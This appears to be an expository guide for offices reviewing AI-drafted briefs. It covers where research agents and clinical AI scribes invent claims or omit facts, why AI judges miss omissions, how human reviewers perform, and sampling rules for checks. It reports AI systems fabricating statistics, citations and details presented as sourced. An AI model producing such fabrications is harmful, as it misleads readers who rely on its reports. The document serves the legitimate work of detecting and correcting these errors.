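Many research agents consist of several models working in sequence. A searcher finds pages and summarizes them, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues studied three open-source systems to find where in this sequence errors arise. They compared each model's output with the material that model had received.

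Models that summarized or took extracts from one document at a time made mistakes least often, in 1% to 15% of the items sampled. Mistakes were much more common when a model combined several documents. AI-Q's searcher made them in 62% of its summaries of several pages, and its researcher made them in 71% of the sentences sampled from its notes.

Not all of these mistakes reached the final report. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors that did reach it began with the orchestrator. About 31% of these final errors were statements that the model's material did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, unsupported statements made up 95% of the errors, and the orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that did not contain it. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the smaller model explains the difference,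 but they did not test the same system with different models.

The most useful cases for a reviewer are those where one model invents a claim and later models copy it accurately. In one case, AI-Q's search tool summarized several articles about a new office at the US Space Force and added that the office had promised to share its tracking data through joint databases. None of the retrieved articles contained this promise. The researcher repeated it in its notes and attached links to real articles. The orchestrator then reworded it as a plan to put the data into "shared SSA databases" (SSA, or space situational awareness, is the tracking of objects in orbit) and cited three real articles.

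A reviewer who compared the report with the researcher's notes would have found a perfect match, so reviewers have to check claims against the original source. Notes, search summaries and abstracts written by a model do not count as the source, even if they come from the same tool and have the right links.

The wording of an error can also become vaguer as it is passed on. In another case, the researcher invented a procedure for scheduling a Google cloud service, including commands that do not appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator reduced this to a general remark about scheduled limits. Such a remark is hard to disprove, which is another reason to fail a claim when no passage supports it, rather than only when a passage contradicts it.

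Offices that build their own drafting tools can reduce these errors by passing on text from the sources rather than notes about them. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes, citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, and recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The gain in recall is not much larger than the margin of error, and about three sentences in ten would still have failed.

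### How reliable the check is

Even careful readers disagree about whether a source supports a sentence. Hirsch and colleagues had two trained annotators classify each of 50 sentences, with a third to settle disagreements. The two agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Classifying a sentence took about ten minutes on average, even though the annotators worked from the agents' notes and did not have to read the original sources. The software's classifications matched the annotators' for 76% of the sentences.

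Part of the difficulty is deciding how much support is enough. The instructions that Hirsch and colleagues gave their judging model, adapted from an earlier project, define "fully supported" as having most of the information in the source. Under that rule, the first sentence of the worked paragraph might pass despite giving the wrong population and the wrong size for the fall in missed appointments, because the year, the kind of reminder and the fact that missed appointments fell are all correct. A reviewer who uses the six points has to judge each one separately, so correct details can't make up for wrong ones.

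Zyskind's results suggest that checking one source at a time makes a large difference. After the models had answered, he asked them to compare each cited paper with the question separately, and supplied the full text where he could. They rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. In a larger set of questions built from published papers, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims (87%) and wrongly rejected 15 of 245 correct ones (6%).

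AI models also decided which claims were wrong, so the true rates could be lower if the models miss the same errors. All the claims were about how closely a paper matched a research question, and other errors, such as a changed unit or a dropped "may", could be harder to catch. Still, the same models had written the wrong claims while composing a whole answer, and they recognized most of them when they had a single paper to compare.

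## Finding claims with no source and facts left out

Suppose a reviewer has looked up all 60 references in the 40-page brief and found that each work exists and supports the sentence that cites it. The brief could still contain an invented claim with no citation, which checking the references wouldn't reveal, or leave out the most important result in one of the 60 works. The reviewer has to go through the draft's sentences to find uncited claims and through the source material to find omissions.

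### Marking the claims that have no source

1. Mark every factual sentence that has no citation, including those in the summary, captions and chart labels.
2. Ask the writer where each one came from.
3. If there is a source, add it and compare it with the sentence.
4. If the sentence is the writer's own judgement, reword it so that readers can tell.
5. Delete the sentences that are left.

Common knowledge needs no source, but the exemption should be narrow. Numbers, dates, rankings, trends and claims about causes should have a source even if they sound familiar. For example, the claim that most local councils now use a certain kind of software sounds reasonable even if no one has counted.

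A citation at the end of a paragraph may cover all of it or only the last sentence. The reviewer should open the source to find out, and mark any sentence the source does not cover. Sentences in the summary don't need citations if they match a sourced sentence in the body.

The writer should not ask a chatbot to supply the missing references, because it could invent them. A reader can see that an uncited claim is unsupported, but may not notice that a citation is fabricated. If the writer finds a real source that differs slightly from the sentence, the writer has to change the sentence to match the source.

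A factual claim still needs a source when it is worded as a judgement, as in "We believe that 70% of councils use the software." "We expect more councils to buy the software, because three of the five we interviewed have set aside money for it" is a judgement with a reason, but the interviews behind it need a source.

Precise details deserve attention first, because a name or number the model made up looks just like one it was given. Clinical notes show what a model does when nobody expects a citation. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, programs that turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a draft note. One patient's name was inaudible, and a scribe called them "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Another patient's pain had "started yesterday", and the note gave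 a specific date in August 2026. The scribes had no patient records to draw on, though, and a scribe in a clinic could properly work out a date from the day of the visit.

### One figure with two origins

Reviewers can sometimes spot an invented figure because the draft uses it twice and gives a different source each time. Suppose page 6 of the brief cites a government survey for the claim that 38% of jobseekers missed an appointment last year, and page 27 attributes the same 38% to interviews with job-centre managers. A writer who had copied the figure from a document would normally name that document both times, but a model can reuse the number and attach whatever source suits the new paragraph.

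The reviewer can search the draft for each important number and compare the sources given for it. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require opening any sources. A mismatch may not be an error, since the managers could have been quoting the survey, or two studies could have reached the same rounded figure, so the reviewer has to open both sources to find out. If only one contains the figure, the other attribution is wrong. If neither does, the figure should come out of the brief, along with any total or conclusion that depends on it.

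Other contradictions can expose errors in the same way. In one consultation from the census by Fox and colleagues, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace. Two scribes recorded the splint as applied, and some of their notes contradicted this in the treatment plan. But searching for contradictions will not catch an invention that a draft repeats consistently, so it can supplement marking uncited claims but cannot replace it.

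### Working from the source to the draft

Omissions are hard to notice because the reader has to remember something that is not on the page. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with additions and wrong statements, which a clinician only has to recognise as wrong. Reviewers can catch omissions by first listing the facts in the source, then looking for each one in the draft.

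Suppose a later page of the invented evaluation of text reminders from the previous section reports that one of the four centres stopped sending the messages after jobseekers complained that relatives had read them. The corrected paragraph in the brief does not mention this, but every sentence in it is accurate and would pass a support check.

| Fact in the evaluation | Importance | In the brief? |
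|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments fell from 24% to 18% | High | Yes |
| The jobseekers had volunteered | High | Yes |
| One centre stopped after complaints about privacy | High | No |
| There were 412 jobseekers | Medium | No |
| The study ended in August | Low | No |

The third line needs correcting because a minister deciding whether to extend the scheme would want to know about the complaints. The writer might add the number of jobseekers and can leave out the month.

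The Fox team put one fact on each line of their own fact lists, with a supporting quotation of no more than 25 words. If the source was ambiguous, the list had to stay ambiguous. A reviewer can adopt these rules unchanged, but should also write the list before reading the draft, or have someone else write it, because the draft will influence which facts seem important.

### How often AI drafts leave things out

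The best evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where a recording shows what the note could have included. Biro and colleagues had medical residents read scripts based on 11 real consultations aloud to two commercial AI scribes, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents then found 127 errors in the notes. Omissions made up 83% of the errors for one product and 54% for the other.

Two other teams began with a list of what each note should contain. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) used such lists to grade five products. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), two clinical experts drew up the lists. According to Fox and colleagues, omissions made up 76.3% of the errors in the first study and 86.3% in the second.

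AI scribes both leave out facts and make them up, and these audits found far more omissions than inventions. People also leave out a lot. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024) compared clinicians' notes with recordings of 49 visits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and only 32 of the notes included a list of medicines.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI scribes, cites a direct comparison in which AI left out less than clinicians did but invented more. So omission could still be the most common fault in AI drafts, even if they leave out less than human ones do.

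The share of errors that are omissions also depends on who counts them. In its own census, the Fox team counted 23.1% of errors as omissions, a smaller share than wrong statements or additions. The AI models that reviewed the suspected errors were told to reject any they could reasonably defend, and leaving a fact out is easier to defend than inventing one. They upheld 6.1% of the suspected omissions and 24.6% of the suspected fabrications.

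The results are closer when studies count notes instead of errors. The census found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians assessed 356 drafts of their own notes and reported omissions in 18%. They rated 7 of the 64 omissions as a serious risk if uncorrected, compared with 9 of the 41 inventions. The numbers are small, but they suggest omissions are more common than inventions and less often dangerous.

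### What AI judges miss

An office might give this work to a second model, often called an AI judge, which reads the source and the draft and reports any problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using 500 pairs of clinical notes, each made up of a sound note and a copy with one planted error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it had something added or altered.

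The team audited 98 of the clinicians' existing notes against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. It could not use the notes as the answer key in that state, so it listed the facts in each transcript and corrected the notes to match.

The researchers tried eight versions of the judge on 495 of the pairs. The versions differed in whether they checked only accuracy or also completeness, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether they were asked once or eight times. A judge got a pair right if it rated the flawed note below the sound one, and a tie counted as half, so guessing would get 0.50 of the pairs right. The versions got between 0.79 and 0.94 right for added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

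In practice, a reviewer has no correct copy of the note to compare it with. The version that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of those without one, so its flags were close to useless. Another version flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of those without one.

Fox and colleagues argue that the judge can compare an invented sentence with the source but has nothing to examine when a fact is left out. People may not have the same weakness, since physicians in another study caught omissions about as often as other planted errors.

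### What a fact list adds

The team found two methods that worked better, and both turn the search for gaps into a series of small checks. In the first, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another model removes weak entries and grades the rest by importance, and a third looks for each fact in the note. The method flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The second method uses a single prompt to have one model list the facts and then check them, with room to reason. It flags any note that scores less than 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

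| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Sound notes that it flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

Even the better method missed more than three in five of the notes that had an omission. The single prompt is cheaper to run and finds more of these notes, but it gives only a score, so the reviewer has to reread the note to find what is missing. The separate steps can identify the specific omission, such as a missing allergy.

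The list alone accounted for only part of the improvement. On a subset of the pairs, a judge that received the list but still gave one overall score improved from 0.57 to 0.63. Checking each fact separately raised the result to 0.79. A human reviewer should likewise answer every line of the list instead of reading it through and forming an impression.

A percentage also summarizes the answers poorly. Sound notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the percentage. At the same rate of false alarms, flagging notes that lacked any critical fact caught 2.7 times as many omissions as flagging notes that fell below a minimum percentage. Knowing that a brief covers 95% of the key facts is therefore little help in judging whether it omits a critical one.

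Both methods missed most or all of the omissions where the note still stated the missing fact somewhere else. For example, a note might leave a finding out of the physical examination section but refer to it in the diagnosis. Of 57 such omissions, the separate steps caught none and the single prompt caught four. The surviving mention was nearly always under a different heading, so a reader who checks only the section where the fact belongs would miss it, but may find it by reading the whole note.

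The equivalent in a brief is a limitation that appears in an appendix but not in the summary. A reviewer who searches the whole document will mark it as present, even though a minister may read only the summary. The reviewer can instead decide where each important fact should appear and look for it there. Fox and colleagues suggest scoring each section separately but have not tested this.

The detection rates also apply only to the planted errors. On 261 real scribe notes, the two methods flagged 22.4% and 44.2% of the notes in which the census had found no error. Some of those flags may have been right, since the census used strict criteria for what it counted. But an office would have to reset the threshold on its own documents.

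The authors sell tools for evaluating AI, and the method with separate steps resembles the way they built the answer key, so it might do better on their test than elsewhere. A simpler fact-list method with different prompts did about as well on the same pairs, which partly addresses this objection. The poor results for ordinary judges may also be out of date, because they had almost no room to reason. When given more room, one judge improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on omissions.

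A fact list also cannot replace the support check, because an invented sentence does not remove any fact from the list. When the team ranked the pairs with added or altered content by the share of listed facts present, this method scored only 0.66, below all eight ordinary judges.

### Reports and briefs

A clinical note can only leave out what was in the transcript, but most reports have no equivalent record to check against. The method should carry over best to documents that summarise a fixed set of material, such as the minutes of a meeting, a digest of consultation responses or a summary of one evaluation. Even for these, the figures from clinical notes can't be used to estimate how many omissions a reviewer would find.

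People also have to agree on which facts matter. Two AI models that graded the importance of details from the consultations agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18). Kappa was 0.66 in a comparison that used written definitions of each grade, although it involved different models and more items. An office could write its own definitions, for example by grading a fact as highly important if it might change the decision the brief is meant to inform.

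A brief with 60 references has too many source facts to list. The reviewer could instead choose the five works that the main conclusions depend on and list about ten facts from each. These should include the main result, the people it applies to, its stated limitations, and any result that conflicts with it. That gives the reviewer about 50 facts to look for in the draft.

A list drawn from the cited works cannot reveal works the writer should have cited but didn't, such as the opposing cases missing from the legal briefs Ehrlich described. Ambient scribes similarly miss facts that nobody says aloud. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a doctor describes a visit about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a patient who had metastatic cancer. Both of them knew about the cancer, so neither mentioned it, and it did not appear in the note. A fact list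 made from the transcript would have missed it too.

So part of the list has to come from outside the draft's sources. The questions in the commissioning letter are a good start, because each should have an answer in the brief. The reviewer can also search for evidence against the main recommendation. Before anyone who knows the subject sees the draft, the reviewer can ask them to write down the studies and objections they expect it to cover.

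## Who should do the checking

A colleague, an AI model or the person who produced the draft could do the checks described so far. They tend to miss different errors, but the experiments suggest that having the source open matters at least as much as who does the checking.

### Physicians reading AI drafts

Biro and colleagues tested human reviewers in a simulation, reported in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before sending them.

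Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors found in four of the replies. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Each error was missed by 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, according to the medical reference service epocrates. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four drafts.

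Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty reply unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the reply and left the error in. Tracked changes in a draft are therefore poor evidence that someone checked its content.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro's team suspected that the many sound drafts had made the physicians less watchful. But the team did not test the same physicians on replies written by people, so we can't tell from the study whether AI drafting had this effect. Reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment found about the same share of the major errors in papers written by people.

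Doctors seem more selective in real clinics than in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots rarely used the drafts and almost always edited those they did use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one pilot in which clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts at first, and only 2.6% with little or no editing. The simulation therefore seems to overstate how often a faulty draft is sent unedited. These findings don't establish how many errors remain in the drafts that clinicians edit and send.

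### Dictated notes, where review worked better

O'Kane and colleagues cite a more encouraging result, in which human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which compared 217 notes that physicians dictated in 2016 with the original recordings.

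Two people reviewed each note. A professional transcriptionist corrected the software's text, and then the physician who had dictated the note read and signed it.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

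The transcriptionists cut significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then cut the remainder by about half. The physicians had a harder job because the transcriptionists had already fixed the easier errors. But the transcriptionists also worked from the recording, so the larger improvement came from checking the text against its source. O'Kane and colleagues leave the transcriptionists out of their summary, and in the AI scribe workflow they describe, only the clinician reviews the draft.

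The software's text had about 38 errors per note, many of them easy to see. Some were nonsense, such as "layman will try therapy" for "lamotrigine therapy" and "cereal" for "serial". A reader who sees several of these in a paragraph knows the text needs correcting.

Other errors read as smoothly as language model text. A 17-year-old was recorded as a 70-year-old, and a patient who "disagreed" with a recommendation was recorded as someone who "did agree". One note omitted "as needed" from a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, and neither reviewer restored the words.

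The transcriptionists reduced errors in ordinary English by 95% and errors in clinical information by 90%. Visible errors were probably somewhat easier to fix, though the comparison is rough because clinical terms can come out garbled too. If the transcriptionists had corrected only what looked wrong, they would have missed most of the errors that read smoothly, so the recording probably explains most of their success with those.

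Physicians also left some visible gaps unfilled. Transcriptionists mark words they cannot make out so that the physician can fill them in, but 16 of the signed notes still had these marks. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

### Fluent text and AI labels

Polished prose probably makes reviewers less careful, but there is little evidence for this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it a plausible concern that none of the studies it found had tested directly.

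The same review describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which established the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions contained only a category, so a wrong verdict can mislead an expert even without fluent prose.

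*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) cites a trial in which management consultants used AI on a task chosen to lie just outside what the model did well. They finished faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Lijo notes that they may have trusted the model too much, or may have seen little reason to check carefully in a low-stakes experiment.

The studies of AI labels in Hu and colleagues' review measured readers' opinions. In one, people were slightly less satisfied with a reply to a patient when told AI had helped write it. In another, volunteers rated replies as more empathetic if the label named a human author. Neither result shows whether a label makes a reviewer look harder for errors.

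### The drafter and the second reader

The person who produced the draft can supply missing files and page numbers fastest and is the right person to ask where an uncited claim came from, but is a poor choice for the final check. The *AQuA Book* forbids analysts to assure their own work, and AI drafting strengthens the case for that rule because, as Ehrlich found, the writer no longer knows where each sentence came from. Even the physicians who had dictated the original words left in about half of the remaining significant errors.

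A second reader has the advantage of not having written the text, but needs the source to make full use of that advantage. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives an example from a simulated patient record. The AI summary stated that the dose of a diabetes medicine had gone up "due to worsening control". A clinician who checked the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the lower one, and that the blood test for diabetes control had not yet been done. An expert reading only the summary would have had no reason to question its explanation.

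### What AI checkers find

An AI model can read a whole document in minutes for a few cents. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested how many errors AI catches by planting 100 in ten psychology papers, altering some passages and deleting others. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made subtler errors and ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The table shows five of the 11 systems on his leaderboard.

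| System | Planted errors found (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | Subscription |

Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, and Fox and colleagues measured the same weakness in AI judges of clinical notes. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a research plan in advance) and about having reported every measure. No system pointed out that either was missing, although a careful reviewer would.

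Litvak did not count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper and found about seven of the planted errors in each. Some of its other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, and some were probably wrong. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments in total, so anyone who pooled them to reach 93 would have to read about 364 per paper, including duplicates.

Litvak used another model to determine which comments matched a planted error, and he checked only some of its results. He also cites a separate study of papers in eight subject areas, in which the best configuration found 71.6% of the planted errors. That makes his top score more believable.

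*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports far worse results from two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to an AI conference. Nearly all of the errors contradicted something else in the same paper. For example, one abstract claimed a 2.5-fold speed-up, but the results section gave 2.25.

The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the numbers and figures. Under the ordinary request, neither model detected any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy "degrades" with depth when the tables show it improving. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models had never received.

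The two results don't conflict, because Alharbi's models are older than most of those Litvak tested and the errors differed too. But they show that "an AI model checked it" means little unless the reviewer also records the model and its instructions. Alharbi removed the reference lists, so his results don't apply to source checks. But inherited checklists already cover most of the kinds of errors in his study, and an office that handed those items to a weak model would be worse off than before.

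Both sets of results may overstate how well reviewers find errors, because planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to write 1,164 contradictions into conference papers. Human raters examined 50 and judged that 34% did not flow coherently from the surrounding sentences. AI reviewers also found fewer contradictions the further they were from a paper's main claims. In a brief, AI reviewers would probably miss a wrong date in a supporting paragraph more often than a reversed conclusion.

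### Checkers that share the drafter's mistakes

Two checkers who each find 60% of the errors will together find 84% if their misses are unrelated. If they miss the same errors, they will still find only 60%. In a brief with 25 wrong claims, four errors would remain in the first case and ten in the second.

Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper, and the repeat runs found no new errors. Adding different systems raised the total from 71 to 93. He did not vary the settings that control how much a model's answers change between runs, so repeats might help a little more than his results suggest.

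Different systems also share weaknesses. All 11 systems missed the same seven of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all 11 missing a particular error would be about one in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100. Some of the systems are versions of the same model, but the pattern extends across companies.

Scores from AI reviewers are also correlated. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference where models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored each submission, and reports an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of models. This measures how far the models agree about a paper's quality, not whether they miss the same errors. The organisers had also tuned the instructions to match human scores, which may have raised the correlation.

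The risk is greatest when a model checks a reference without looking it up. A model trained on text similar to the drafting model's would probably accept an invented reference like the one Naddaf and Quill examined, because the two models have learned the same patterns. The same false reference may be in both models' training data. A human reader can also share the drafter's mistakes, for instance by getting background on the subject from the chatbot that wrote the draft.

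A second pass by the same model is still useful for removing false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers, then uses it again to check each reported mistake and drop those that aren't real. However, the second pass examines only what the first one flagged, so it can't catch errors the first one missed.

### Why the checker has to open the sources

Lijo measured what an AI reviewer catches with and without the source. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Each faulty brief had one wrong figure planted in it, such as one from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' financial statements, and nine lookups covered every line.

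| Lookups allowed | Wrong figures caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The companies had filed the statements after the model's training data were collected, so the model could not have remembered the right figures. All the wrong numbers were believable, and without a lookup the reviewer caught none of them. A checker likewise can't rely on memory when a brief cites recent data.

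In another part of the experiment, the reviewer chose how many lines to look up, and it chose fewer when told that the drafter was more reliable than it really was. Sixteen wrong figures got through, all in reviews where the reviewer never looked at a line that exposed the error. The reviewer corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it did look at such a line.

Lijo's experiment was small and used one reviewer model, and comparing two numbers is easier than deciding whether a paragraph supports a claim. A sister model had written the drafts, but Lijo's program planted the errors, so the experiment did not test whether the two models make the same mistakes. Zyskind's experiment came closer to testing this, and its models rejected most of their own wrong claims once they could compare each claim with the paper it cited.

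### A division of labour

Software suits comparisons that must cover every item, because it checks the fifty-eighth reference as thoroughly as the first. People are better placed to decide how much support is enough and which facts matter, since both depend on what the document is for. In the invented evaluation of text reminders, for example, a study of volunteers at four rural job centres might be enough to support a sentence about what has been tried, but it is not enough to support a recommendation to extend the scheme nationally.

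| Task | First pass | Who decides doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Supply files, page numbers and the origins of uncited claims | The drafter | Second reader |
| Look up every reference, search for every quotation, compare every repeated figure | Software | Second reader |
| Find the passage behind each claim and compare the two | An AI model from a different company than the drafting model, with the source text | Second reader, with the source open |
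| List the facts that must appear | A person who has not read the draft | Whoever commissioned the brief, or a subject expert |
| Look for each listed fact in the draft | An AI model | Second reader |

In the 40-page brief, the AI checker would return a copied passage and page number for each of the 150 claims. A simple text search can confirm that each passage is in the source. If the checker flags 30 claims as doubtful, the second reader can spend most of the available time on those and on the claims that the main recommendation depends on.

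The mammogram experiment suggests that the second reader should decide whether the passage supports the claim before seeing the model's verdict. This takes a little longer, but a reader who sees "supported" first may simply agree with it.

### Objections

One serious objection to using an AI checker is that nobody looks at the claims it passes. If it finds 71% of 25 wrong claims, it passes about seven, and a reader who sees only the flagged claims won't see those. Someone therefore also has to check a sample of the passed claims.

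People may also be no better at the disputed cases. Biro's physicians caught about a third of the errors, while Litvak's best system caught 71%. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but these figures give no reason to assume that the human verdict is right. Experts also disagree with each other. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites a study in which evaluators agreed only moderately on what type of error an AI answer contained and how risky it was. For a claim that the main recommendation depends on, a second opinion is worth the time, and the readers should write down their reasons.

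Judging importance may not need a person every time either. Fox and colleagues defined grades of seriousness for errors in clinical notes, and two clinicians later used the definitions to regrade 32 findings. They matched the existing grade for 25 and were never more than one grade away. The sample is small and one of the clinicians co-wrote the study, but the result suggests that people could write the definitions and let a model do the first sorting.

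The remaining objection is that checking takes time. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer correcting an AI reply than writing their own. The same could happen with a brief. If nearly every sentence in a passage needs comparing with a source, a writer may finish sooner by reading the sources first and drafting the passage by hand.

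## How much to check, and the revised checklist

An office with limited time has to decide which checks must cover the whole draft and which can cover a sample. The choice depends on how common each type of error is and how much harm a single instance can do.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose two of the 60 references in the 40-page brief are fabricated and a reviewer looks up ten at random. The chance of missing both is 50/60 × 49/59, or 69%. A reviewer who looks up 30 still has a 25% chance of missing both. To have a 95% chance of finding both, the reviewer would have to look up 59.

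Ansari found that 92% of the affected NeurIPS papers had only one or two fabricated references, so the existence check has to cover every reference. Software can do this quickly. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) reports that its program took at most 35 seconds per paper and about 12 minutes for 100 conference papers. However, the same program found only 55% of the faulty references in Badalova and Mayr's test.

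A person can look up 60 citations in an afternoon. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) calls it impractical to verify every citation by hand, but that study covered 741,656 citations.

Unsupported claims are usually more common, so a small sample is more likely to find one. If 30 of the brief's 150 claims are unsupported, a reviewer who checks a random sample of ten and recognises every unsupported claim in it has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of them, the chance falls to about 73%.

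On average the sample will include two of the 30 unsupported claims. Finding them can show that the draft is bad, but correcting them still leaves 28 in the brief.

### What a clean sample means

If a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

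If a reviewer checks 50 of the 150 claims and finds no errors, the approximate 95% upper limit on the error rate is 3/50, or 6%, which is nine claims in the whole brief. The exact limit is lower, at seven, because the reviewer has already cleared a third of the brief. If the reviewer checks only ten claims and finds no errors, the exact limit is 37 wrong claims, well above the 25 expected at the human error rate in medical journals. To be 95% confident that no more than two claims are wrong, the reviewer would have to check 95 and find no errors.

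*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also warns that a count of zero depends on how thoroughly people looked. Likewise, a reviewer who skims 50 claims may find nothing wrong.

The rule also requires a random sample. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a checking program that instead picks the most important statements, one for every 10,000 characters up to ten, then up to three more that look suspicious. This is a sensible way to protect the main conclusions, but the result is weak evidence of the error rate in the rest of the draft. A reviewer can draw a random sample by numbering the claims and using a random number generator.

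An office also needs to decide how many errors in a sample of ten are enough to send the draft back. The table shows how often a reviewer who recognises every error would send the brief back under each of two rules.

| Wrong claims among the 150 | Return if at least one of ten is wrong | Return if at least two of ten are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 1% |
| 25 | 85% | 52% |
| 30 | 90% | 63% |
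| 60 | Over 99% | 96% |

The stricter rule would send back most drafts of ordinary human quality, so reviewers might soon ignore it. The looser rule lets through more than a third of drafts with 30 wrong claims, which is acceptable only if a fuller support check follows.

### When checking is worth the time

Lijo, an independent researcher, offers a way to decide how long to check in his preprint of October 2026. His model uses these quantities:

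- *q* is the chance that a draft contains an error.
- *V* is the number of minutes someone spends checking it.
- κ (the Greek letter kappa, here unrelated to the measure of agreement) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error found during the check.
- *c* is the number of minutes it costs to deal with an error that nobody finds until later.

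If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where e is about 2.718, so each extra minute adds less to the chance than the one before. If κ is five minutes, the chance is 63% after five minutes, 86% after ten and 95% after 15.

At the start, a minute of checking has a probability of roughly *q*/κ of finding an error, and each error found saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking therefore saves more time than it takes if *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ is more than one, or equivalently if *q* is more than κ/(*c* − *R*). In Lijo's example, κ is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, because an error that gets out takes up ten hours. The threshold for *q* is then 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. If fewer than about one draft in 118 contains an error, checking takes more time than it saves.

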